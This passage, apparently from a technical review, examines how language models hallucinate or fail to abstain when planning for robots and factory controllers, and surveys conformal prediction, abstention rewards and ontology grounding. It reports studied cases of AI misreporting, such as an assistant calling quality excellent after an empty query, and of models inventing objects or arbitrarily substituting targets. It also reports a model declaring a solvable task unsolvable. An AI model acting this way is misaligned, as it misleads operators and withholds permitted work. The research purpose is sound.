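A model may contain usable signs that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ten fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that do not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed.

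Their measurement uses the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. Just before the first token of a reply, they take the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtract the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. It was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But it was still positive for 27% of them on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

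Each layer of a model adds to a running total from which the model computes these scores, so the margin can be split into contributions from individual components. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and looked for those whose gates resisted pressure to open or close. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to outweigh them.

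Moderately strengthening the late components reduced unwarranted answers from about 30% to 20%, but it also raised unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small separate classifier that took these components' contributions as input did better. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12 points, to 81%, and cut unwarranted abstentions to 13%, by drawing on information that the models contained but did not use in their replies.

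None of this involved machine instructions, and the study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. There is also a reason to expect the problem to be worse in code. Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin at the start of a reply, where "I don't know" is a natural way to begin. Once a model has written `LiftTarget :=`, the grammar of Structured Text calls for a value. The model could still add a comment saying that the position is uncertain, but few programs in its training text are likely to contain one. (How models respond to tasks that are impossible on the given machine is the subject of the next section.)

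### Languages and interfaces with little training text

A fact can also be missing because hardly anybody has published it. Python code is widely published, but much of the code that runs factories and vehicles is private, and each machine has its own list of signals.

Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested whether language models could write a small Python program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use a particular software kit and the Vehicle Signal Specification, a standard list of signal names for cars. They tried three prompts. The first only stated the task, the second added a list of 20 signals, and the third added a partly written program with gaps to fill. After each failure, they gave the model the error messages and had it try again.

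Each program started with a score of 1.0 and lost 0.2 for an error that stopped it compiling or running and 0.1 for a wrong or misused signal. The table gives the scores for the first and last attempts, in that order.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.2, then 0.4 | 0.2, then 0.4 |
| With signal list | 0.4, then 0.4 | 0.3, then 0.7 | 0.5, then 0.7 |
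| With list and partial program | 0.8, then 1.0 | 0.9, then 1.0 | 0.9, then 0.9 |

Seven smaller models that ran offline produced nothing sensible with any prompt. The other three models' errors were mostly broken syntax, references to things the program had not defined, and misuse of the software kit, such as importing a nonexistent module.

Given only the task, all three models invented vehicle signals. Adding the list of signals stopped these hallucinations but left a grounding failure, in which the models confused two real signals and chose `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.System.Mode` over the correct `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`. Codex eventually declared the task unsolvable with the signals provided, although the other two models solved it with the same list. The study cannot give an error rate because it used one task and a score devised for the study, and all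 of these models are now old. It does show clearly that the kind of error changes as the context grows.

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It covers 18 domain-specific languages, which are languages for a single field, such as circuit design or database queries. The 18 include Structured Text and an XML format for robot behaviour trees. Seven models wrote programs in every language. On average, 31% of the programs passed a syntax check, and only 12% did what the task required. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, compared with 8% for the choice of model.

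On the 31 Structured Text tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best with 39% correct, and three of the seven models got only 10%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, so these figures don't show how well the best models a factory could buy today would do. With so few tasks, each one changes a model's score by about three percentage points.

The results offer some evidence that missing knowledge is the problem. Languages that demand more specialised vocabulary and concepts had lower scores (a correlation of −0.51), but this is weak evidence because there were only 18 languages, and the correlation is not statistically significant after a strict correction for testing several factors. An experiment on five of the languages provides stronger evidence. Returning error messages to the model raised correctness by about 4 points, supplying relevant documents raised it by 8, and doing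 both raised it by 16.

Lack of text is not the whole story, however. Zhou and colleagues describe three other patterns:

- **Misleading resemblance.** Verilog, a language for digital circuits, had one of the highest scores, at 42%. Verilog-A looks similar but describes analogue circuits, and the models did far worse on it. Structured Text may set the same trap with its Pascal-like syntax, since an ordinary Pascal program does not start again from the top every 10 milliseconds.
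- **Older versions.** Models asked for SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, often wrote fragments in the style of version 1. Here the model has seen plenty of text, but of the wrong kind.
- **Structure.** Behaviour trees need little special vocabulary, yet fewer than 1% of the models' trees were correct. A tree determines which action a robot tries first and what it does if that fails, and the models arranged the parts wrongly or left some out. The check examined the tree's structure and data flow, not a robot's behaviour, so it may have rejected some trees that would have worked.

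### Keeping track of what each action changes

A language model needs to know the state of the world at each step to put actions in the right order, because earlier actions determine whether the next one's preconditions hold. Unless other software tracks the state, the model has to work it out from the initial description and all the actions so far.

Suppose bin A has room for five workpieces and a plan sorts twelve. The line `place(workpiece_9, bin_A)` looks equally plausible whether the bin is full or empty, but it is valid only if fewer than five of the eight earlier workpieces went into bin A. No single line of the plan contains that number, so the model has to keep count, and a miscount carries over into every later step.

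The best language models now solve planning tasks about as well as classical planners, which are programs that search systematically through possible actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared the two on 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition, using a validation program to check every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners. Older models were poor at planning, and the missing steps that Li and colleagues found in so many of the 2024 plans are one result. A series of influential studies concluded that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, but that is no longer true.

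Corrêa and colleagues also replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones, which leaves the logic unchanged. Gemini's performance fell, though it remained competitive with the best planners. The drop suggests that the model relies partly on the meanings of words such as "gripper" and "empty". This could matter in a factory, where a program may refer to a sensor as `DI_07` and the sensor's function is recorded in a wiring diagram instead.

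The strongest models no longer have an obvious weakness in tracking a well-described state, although Gemini still failed on 115 tasks. Physical machines are harder in another way, because their actions can fail. A formal planning task lists the complete initial state and the exact effects of every action, so `pick(workpiece_1)` always leaves the workpiece in the gripper. If a real gripper closes on nothing, a model can apply every rule correctly and still have the wrong state, because the rules assume the pick succeeded.

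### Whether hallucination can ever be eliminated

Some researchers claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, attribute a proof to Xu and colleagues (2024), who count any disagreement between a computable model and a computable true answer as a hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, present a version of the proof and conclude that hallucination is mathematically inevitable.

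The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor:

1. List all possible models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on. Both lists are infinite.
2. Look at what model h0 outputs for input s0, and define the "true" answer to s0 as something else.
3. Do the same for h1 and s1, for h2 and s2, and so on down the lists.
4. Every model is now wrong about at least one input.

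Mohsin and colleagues add that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many inputs. (The formula in their proof, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so as printed it gives each model only one failure. Using a list that repeats every model infinitely often fixes the proof.) They also argue from the halting problem that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, so no model can either.

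The diagonal argument is mathematically sound, but it proves less than the word "inevitable" suggests. The proof constructs its "true" answers to contradict the models, so they are not facts about anything, and nothing connects them to questions a user might ask. The argument also counts any failure to give the true answer as a hallucination. By this definition, a model that replied "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer would be hallucinating, even though an engineer would consider it a great success.

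The argument also requires infinitely many inputs, but the gripper cell has only a finite number. Its eight sensors are each TRUE or FALSE, which gives 256 combinations. With eight steps in the sequence, there are at most 2,048 situations, each with 24 possible combinations of outputs. An engineer could in principle write down the right outputs for all 2,048 in a table. The diagonal construction uses one input per model, so it runs out of inputs after 2,048 models, and infinitely many models remain, including one that gives the correct table. The halting problem doesn't rule out checking the sequence either, because a controller has finite memory. Given a finite description of the plant, software can in principle go through every state and find out whether the sequence reaches step 8, though large programs may have too many states to check in practice.

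Mohsin and colleagues also make a more practical argument, that a model of finite size cannot memorise an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This is true, and a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for wiring and torque values. But the facts about one machine are limited, and an engineer can keep them in a file.

The table of 2,048 situations covers the controller's choice of outputs, but it does not interpret what a user meant by "the usual bin". It also cannot account for anything the sensors do not report, such as whether bin A is full. One more sensor would close that second gap, which has nothing to do with computability.

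## When the request cannot be carried out: inventing, substituting, refusing or asking

Suppose an operator of the gripper cell types "Put this one in bin C". The cell has only bins A and B, so this is an *infeasible request*, a task that is impossible with the objects or machine at hand. A model has four main ways to respond:

- It can invent a bin and write `LiftTarget := 3`.
- It can substitute bin B.
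- It can refuse and reply that the cell has no bin C.
- It can ask whether the operator meant A or B.

Refusing and asking are both forms of *abstention*, which means declining to give an instruction, or asking a question, instead of guessing.

Inventing is always wrong here, because the cell has no position 3, whatever the operator meant. Substituting is fine if the user would accept either object. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who wants a soda when a Coke and a Sprite are on the table. Refusing suits requests that no further information could make possible, such as moving a workpiece to a shelf outside the lift's reach. Asking makes sense when the user can supply the missing fact. The request for bin C is probably such a case, since the operator may have typed the wrong letter.

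An ambiguous request such as "put it in the bin" differs from an impossible one because the cell can carry it out in two ways. Refusing would be unhelpful, so the choice is between picking a bin and asking which one is meant.

A mobile robot can also go and look before it decides. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, cite a psychology experiment in which people misremembered where an item was about one time in seven, so robots should expect requests for things that are somewhere else. In their simulated buildings, a robot has to search the room before it reports "not found". Adding a "not found" option to an existing navigation system could make it give up too early. Their best system scored 6.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching the right room, deciding correctly, and searching thoroughly but efficiently.

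### Tasks that do not fit the scene

Chakraborty and colleagues tested what models do when the task does not match the scene. They adapted tasks from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which uses the household simulators VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model receives a written task and a list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. It returns goals, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is inside the washing machine", which other software would turn into actions.

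The paper's definition of a hallucination covers any object outside the scene and any state outside the set of states that objects can have. Taken literally, it would not count a folded chair as a hallucination, because clothes can be folded, so "folded" is in the set. The paper's examples are stricter and compare each state with the list for that particular object.

The 2,574 test prompts make the task and the scene disagree in four ways:

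| Change | Example | Right response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a distractor to the task | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", with no printer in the scene | The original goals | 438 |
| Remove an object from the scene | "Place the books into the carton", with no books | No goals | 1,260 |
| Rename objects in the scene | The task says "bucket" and the scene lists a pail | The original goals, with the scene's names | 438 |
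| Replace the whole scene | "Place book on the shelf", with only a scanner, a table and a floor | No goals | 438 |

Two metrics measure these inventions. CHAIR is the share of objects (or states) in an output that are hallucinated. POPE is the share of objects on a list of known absent objects that appear in the output. If a model names four objects and invents one, CHAIR is 25%. If the invented object is one of two on the list, POPE is 50%.

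Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 models. These are the CHAIR rates for objects in VirtualHome for six of them, in per cent:

| Model | Unchanged task | Distractor | Object removed | Renamed | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
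| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Hallucination rates for replaced scenes, as measured by POPE, ranged from 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71% for Qwen 14B. Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the tasks specify simple movements and leave less for the model to fill in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented no objects there when the scene was wrong for the task.

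Not every hallucination in these counts would do harm. In the printer example, one model added the goal that the robot should not touch the printer, which the robot cannot violate because the scene has no printer. Hallucinations in replaced scenes are more worrying because the whole task depends on the missing objects.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a CHAIR rate of 36.0% in replaced scenes with its reasoning mode on and 18.4% with it off. The reasoning that some smaller models wrote out shows how this can happen. It included the fact that the washing machine was missing from the list, followed by the inference that the task implied one, and the models then added it.

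Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three of the smaller models feedback and a second try. A general remark that the answer did not match the scene lowered Llama 3 8B's POPE rate for replaced scenes from 66% to 59%, and feedback naming the missing objects lowered it to 25%. For distractors, the same feedback lowered the rate from 61% to zero, so the model could drop an incidental object much more easily than it could give up the task. To name the missing objects, however, software must already have detected that the model invented them, and it could then block the plan instead.

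Goals that contained no invented objects were often wrong too. When the scene was wrong for the task and the model invented nothing, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly refused or gave no goals in 74% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama 3.3 70B in 19%. When only one or a few objects were missing, the best figure was 20%. In the remaining cases the models used objects that were present, as when one turned on a shower because there was no washing machine. In another case, a model asked to pick up and stroke a cat replied that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. A check that only compares object names with the scene would accept both goals.

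The 20% may be a little harsh, since Chakraborty and colleagues count any goal as wrong when a task object is missing. If someone asked for a load of washing and there was no soap, loading the machine and reporting the problem would be reasonable.

### Newer models still guess

The models in HEAL date from 2024 to mid-2025. *3D-VCD* (2026) reuses HEAL's distractor prompts to test a method that compares a model's predictions for the true scene with those for a distorted one. The method cut invented states for Qwen 14B from 16% to 5%. But the language models the paper reports on this test, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, are both among HEAL's twelve, so the results provide little evidence about newer models.

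RoboAbstention, a benchmark introduced in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), is a better guide to 2026 models. It pairs 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 generated instructions that a robot should not carry out as they stand. Some name an object that is not in the photograph, some fit several objects equally well, and others contradict themselves or require a sense the robot lacks, such as smell.

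All six main models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually went ahead anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. On average, the six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions involving missing objects but only 2.6% of those involving ambiguous ones. So a planner like these might well question an instruction to use a missing bin C, but if told to "put it in the bin" when there are several, it would almost certainly just pick one.

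GPT 5.4's errors fit this pattern. Yeke and colleagues had another model sort the errors into groups. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT 5.4 arbitrarily chose one plausible target. It invented a target in 430 cases, and in another 188 it compensated for a missing sense with a physical test, such as squeezing an object. GPT 5.4 again did worse at higher reasoning settings, where it abstained less often.

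On a subset of 1,000 tasks, adding a few lines to the prompt that told the model it may abstain and gave examples raised abstention from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT 5.4 Mini. This suggests that the models can recognise most of these problems but don't abstain by default. However, the benchmark contains only instructions that call for abstention, so a planner that refused every request would score 100%. These figures don't measure how many good instructions the cautious prompt would block.

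Yeke and colleagues count 287 "search and act" plans as failures because the model assumed that the search would succeed. This label is debatable. A single photograph cannot show that there is no rubber duck in the drawer, so a plan to search for the duck first might be sensible.

### When a robot cannot say no

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a command directly into motion, often cannot refuse in words. A robot that does not complete an impossible task may therefore seem to have declined it when it actually tried and failed.

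In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) ran each impossible task alongside a possible version with the same starting scene. They tested eight models on 1,413 such tasks, each with and without an instruction to check the premises first. The impossible versions involved contradictory commands, missing objects, false spatial relations or physically impossible actions.

With the conflicts, the models' success rate at reaching the original goal fell by at least 17 percentage points, and by 56 for OpenVLA. But when a model succeeded at the possible version of a task and failed at the impossible one, it often still headed for the original target, and its first 20 movements were similar in both versions. Telling the models to check the premises did not consistently help, and it made some of them worse at valid tasks.

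*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket still reached for the bottle's usual place after the bottle was gone. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Other software has to decide whether the task is possible before a model like this starts moving.

### A laboratory agent that assumed too much

The requests so far have something visibly wrong with them, but a request can also leave something out. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories from plain-language requests. The agent used Claude models and software that checks each protocol for problems such as nonexistent devices or out-of-range values. In 65 trials of colour-mixing tasks in a simulated laboratory, 97% of the protocols were right at the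 first attempt.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the main source of errors was the agent making assumptions when it should have asked the scientist. In one protocol, it assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. In the colour-mixing task, it decided arbitrarily whether settings such as mixing time could vary continuously or only in steps. These choices used real devices and permitted values, so they passed the checks.

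The 97% counted as correct seems to include protocols with such arbitrary choices. Only two trials counted as failures, one for a missing line of Python and one because the protocol mixed colours without first fetching a beaker.

A harder request was to optimise a crystallisation process. The agent's first version optimised only yield, whereas the laboratory's existing program also optimises purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also varied the shaking speed, which the existing program keeps constant. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the open-ended request more than the agent. That is partly fair, but the agent did better once it had a tool for asking the scientist up to ten questions. It asked for the objectives, which the request had not stated, before writing the protocol. In several trials it also pointed out that calibration was slow and asked whether to separate it, so that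 the laboratory would not have to repeat it in every run.

### Conformal prediction

An agent that can ask questions still has to decide when to ask. The best-known statistical method for making this decision in robots is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model that is long out of date, but the method works with any model that assigns probabilities to options.

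For each request, the model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which one is right, and the software reads off the probability of each letter. These probabilities may be badly wrong. *Conformal prediction* corrects for this with a *calibration set*, a collection of example requests for which people have marked the right action. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. With N examples and a tolerated error rate of ε, the procedure is:

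```
score of an example = 1 − (probability of the right action)
k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up
q = the k-th smallest score
prediction set = every action with probability ≥ 1 − q
```

If the prediction set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the gripper cell has 400 calibration examples and the engineer tolerates an error rate of 15%. Then k is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.72, the threshold is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. To keep the arithmetic short, give the model only three candidate actions:

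| Candidate action | "Put it in the usual bin" | "Put it in the first bin" |
|---|---|---|
| Place in bin A | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Place in bin B | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Leave at the end stop | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Prediction set | A and B | A |
| Result | Ask the operator | Go to bin A |

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the right action for at least 85% of new requests. If the new request comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st smallest calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger prediction sets and asks for clarification more often.

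The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set of 400 could give a true rate of about 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter threshold, chosen so that the true rate is at least 85% for 99% of possible calibration sets.

The assumption about the source is the one most likely to fail in a factory. If the engineer adds a third bin, or a new shift uses different names for the bins, the old examples no longer represent the new requests, and the guarantee stops holding without warning. Multi-step plans raise a related problem, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo handles this by treating a whole sequence as one example and using the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps.

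In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, KnowNo got 76% of the plans right, against a target of 75%. Without help, the model got 41% right. Reaching 76% required questions at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

In an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The gap reflects another limit of the guarantee, which covers the choice of action. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it extends to the finished task only if the text describes the scene correctly, the robot can execute the action and the person answers truthfully.

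For dangerous movements, a 15% error rate would be far too high, but the size of the calibration set limits how low an engineer can set the rate. With 400 examples and a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, k is 401, but there are only 400 scores. The method then has to include every action, so the robot always asks. An engineer needs at least 999 examples to guarantee a 0.1% error rate without making the robot always ask.

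*CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for conformal prediction when training the model, so that the prediction sets become smaller and the robot needs to ask for help less often.

### What a question costs

Conformal prediction fixes an error rate and accepts however many questions that takes. Another approach puts a price on each question. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, use this for robots that follow spoken commands and pointing gestures. In simplified notation, with R for the reward for a correct action and C for the cost of a question:

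```
value of acting = (probability of the likeliest target) × R
value of asking = (expected value of acting after the answer) − C
```

The robot asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting at once. In one trial, a person pointed towards several bottles, and the robot gave the two most likely ones probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The method drops the unlikely candidates and rescales the rest, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. If R is the reward for choosing the right bottle and C is the penalty for asking, acting at once is worth 0.57R. A yes-or-no question that separates the two bottles makes the robot certain, so asking is worth R − C. The robot should therefore ask if C is less than 0.43R.

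This rule gives a wrong action a value of zero, as if grasping the wrong bottle did no harm. For a machine that can break things, an engineer would want to add a penalty D for a wrong action. Asking is then the better choice whenever C is less than 0.43 × (R + D), so if D is large, the robot should ask even when its doubt is small. The rule also relies on the model's own confidence, which Lu and colleagues did not calibrate, so it has no guarantee like KnowNo's.

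Allowing one question raised the share of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%, but the test covered only eight tasks with three trials each, so the difference is two trials out of 24.

*PACT* (2026) builds the cost of questions into the score:

```
clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)
```

A robot that is right 80% of the time and never asks questions scores 0.80, while one that is right 95% of the time but asks at every step scores 0.475. This scoring may be fair for a household helper, whose owner would soon tire of the questions. For a machine tool, accuracy should matter more than avoiding questions, because answering one takes seconds and a collision can stop the machine for days.

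### Rewarding abstention

As Kalai and colleagues argue, scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know" encourages models to guess. Developers can instead reward abstention in training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. In the bin C case, "I can't do that" would earn 0.3, while "I can't do that because the cell has no bin C" would earn the full point and be far more useful to the operator.

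Users who cannot retrain a model can announce rewards in the prompt. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this for factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering pays only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed some principles of honesty. After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway, to find out whether it had held back a right answer or a wrong one. GPT-5 mini gave these results on questions about mostly obscure facts:

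| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Announced rewards | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The simple instruction gave the lowest error rate but suppressed more than half of the right answers. With the same instruction, the much smaller Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. The announced rewards kept far more right answers, though GPT-5 mini did not follow them exactly. If GPT-5 mini had accurately estimated its chance of being right and answered only when that chance was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers should have been wrong. Ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong.

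## Grounding instructions in ontologies and knowledge graphs

Rewarding a model for abstaining still leaves it to judge what exists. An engineer can instead write down which bins, stations and sensors a machine has, in a knowledge graph whose terms come from an ontology, and connect that graph to the model. There are four main ways to make the connection, and each stops different errors. (Some systems also use graphs to search documents, which the next section covers.)

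Take the request "Put this one in the scrap bin". Suppose that bin A of the gripper cell receives good parts and bin B receives scrap, and that the cell's graph includes these facts:

```
(bin_A, is a, Bin)
(bin_B, is a, Bin)
(bin_A, receives, good_parts)
(bin_B, receives, scrap)
(workpiece_1, lies at, end_stop)
```

The right plan is `pick(workpiece_1)` followed by `place(workpiece_1, bin_B)`. A model could invent a name such as `scrap_bin`, choose bin A, or get the steps wrong. The graph could also be wrong.

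### Putting the vocabulary in the prompt

The simplest method is to copy the ontology's terms and the relevant facts into the prompt, before the request. If `bin_B` and `scrap` appear on the same line, the model will probably write the right plan. But the prompt only changes the probabilities of the next tokens, so the model could still invent the name `scrap_bin`.

Martorana, Urgese and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Bots*, measured how closely models keep to a vocabulary given in the prompt. They gave five models images of a simulated kitchen, an ontology for robots and the task of tidying up. The models had to produce one graph of the scene and another of the robot's actions, using only the ontology's terms. Each set-up ran ten times. The median share of terms that came from the ontology was 90% for OpenAI's o1, 86% for Llama 4 Maverick, 51% for Llama 4 Scout and zero for the other two.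 Some set-ups produced no valid graph, which lowers these figures, and today's models would probably do better. Still, even the best of the five invented terms despite an explicit instruction not to.

Correct terms don't guarantee a complete plan either. In one action graph from o1, the robot picks up the jam, opens the fridge and puts the jam down, but the graph doesn't specify where the jam should go.

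A prompt can also include rules from the ontology. *Onto-LLM-TAMP* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm in a kitchen. If a user asks for a banana, an apple and a bowl on a plate, a model tends to follow the word order and put the bowl on top of the fruit. The software picks out the verb and the objects, looks up each object's type, and finds the matching rules. For "put", crockery has priority 1 and food has priority 2, so the software adds an instruction to the prompt to place crockery before food.

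They compared this with the same kind of planner without the rules, on ten tasks with 100 runs each. These are the shares of correct plans for four of the tasks:

| Request | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, banana and apple onto a plate | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Banana, apple and bowl onto a plate | 30.7% | 99.4% |
| Crockery to the right table, boxed food to the left | 0% | 48.1% |
| Stack the cup and plates | 0% | 68.1% |

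(A hundred runs that each pass or fail should give whole percentages, and the paper does not explain the decimals.)

The rules helped a lot when the user listed the objects in a misleading order, but much less when the request named categories, such as "crockery items", instead of particular objects. It is unclear how much of the gain is due to the ontology, because the rule more or less gives the model the answer, and Ud Din and colleagues did not test a prompt with the same advice typed in by hand. Extra rules could also do harm. When two robotics experts graded plans from several models, Gemini's score on one stacking task fell from 100 to 10 when the rules were added to the prompt.

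The method also depends on the software finding the right rules. Ud Din and colleagues report that this step was about 90% accurate on the ten tasks and 78% accurate on requests with typos, stray punctuation and unusual phrasing. The software recognises five verbs: clean, arrange, put, serve and stack. If the gripper cell used the same list, an operator who typed "chuck this one in the scrap bin" would get no rules.

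### Restricting the output to identifiers that exist

Software can also prevent a model from writing a name that is not on a list. The usual technique is *constrained decoding*, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes. Before the model adds a token, the software tests whether each token in the vocabulary would be a valid continuation of the text so far. It then sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and picks from the rest, without changing the model itself.

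In the gripper cell, the only valid names after `place(workpiece_1,` are `bin_A` and `bin_B`. The table shows how this restriction affects made-up probabilities, treating each name as a single token. The prompt includes each bin's purpose in one case and only the names in the other.

| Name | With purposes: before | With purposes: after | Names only: before | Names only: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
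| `scrap_bin` | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| `bin_B` | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| `bin_A` | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

If the prompt states the bins' purposes, the restriction removes a mistake and the model will probably choose the right bin. If the prompt gives only their names, the restriction stops the model from writing something the cell's software would have rejected, but the model will then probably send scrap to the bin for good parts, and the software won't catch the error. A sensible list would therefore also include an entry such as `none_of_these`, because without it a request for bin C can only end in bin A or bin B.

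In the clearest experiment with restricted identifiers, *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) studied an assistant at Siemens that answers questions about factory data. The assistant does not move any machines, but its mistakes could easily mislead the people who run them. During development, a user asked for defect trends at the bonding station. The model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a database query for a station named "BOND-1". The query returned nothing because the station's identifier was S4. The model treated the empty result as an absence of defects and reported that quality was excellent, although the bonding station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

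Chethan then ran a controlled test on six simulated operations, from aircraft parts to a warehouse, with 12 everyday questions for each and 72 in total. In one condition, the model could write any text as the identifier. In the other, it had to choose from a list taken from the ontology, and the software also checked the choice before running the query.

With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. The rate was between 33% and 50% in every industry, and the invented names were like those a real factory might use, such as "TABLET-PRESS-1". With the list, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

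The baseline was very weak, however. Nobody could work out from general knowledge that a bonding station is called S4, so the free-text condition mostly shows that the model guesses when it lacks a fact. Chethan acknowledges that an ordinary list of permitted values, without an ontology, would probably have prevented most of the inventions. The test did not include a prompt with example identifiers or a search of plant documents, which a factory would probably try first.

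The published counts for the free-text condition are also inconsistent. Of the 72 calls, 14 counted as correct, and three of those used an identifier from the wrong industry. In the results table, another 27 calls were valid queries that returned nothing, but according to the text, those empty results came from the invented identifiers, which would leave 27 calls unexplained. The inconsistency does not affect the comparison of 31 with zero, but it makes the 19% accuracy figure hard to interpret.

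Results from other function calls show that a restriction that makes calls valid does not necessarily make them correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. Restricting the format did not improve accuracy for Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed. For Qwen3-8B, the share of well-formed calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5. This restriction applied to the format of a call, not to a list of machine parts, but the same problem applies to both because a valid call can still have the wrong argument.

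### Querying the graph afterwards

Software can instead let the model write a plan freely, then check the plan against the graph. For `place(workpiece_1, scrap_bin)`, the software searches the graph for a bin named `scrap_bin`, finds none and prompts the model for a new plan. If the model wrote `bin_A`, which is in the graph, the plan passes.

A graph can support stricter checks than this. Suppose an inspection camera has already added the fact (`workpiece_1`, has status, `rejected`), and the ontology has a rule that rejected parts may go only into a bin that receives scrap. A plan that puts the part in bin A then breaks the rule, and the software can reject it, which it could not do with a plain list of names. If the camera had not recorded the status and only the operator's words indicated that the part was scrap, nothing in the graph would contradict bin A.

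The check also has to treat the graph as complete. Under OWL, the absence of `scrap_bin` from the graph would not prove that the cell has no such bin. Bozcuoğlu and Liu avoid this problem by using Prolog, a logic programming language in which a query fails when no fact or rule supports it.

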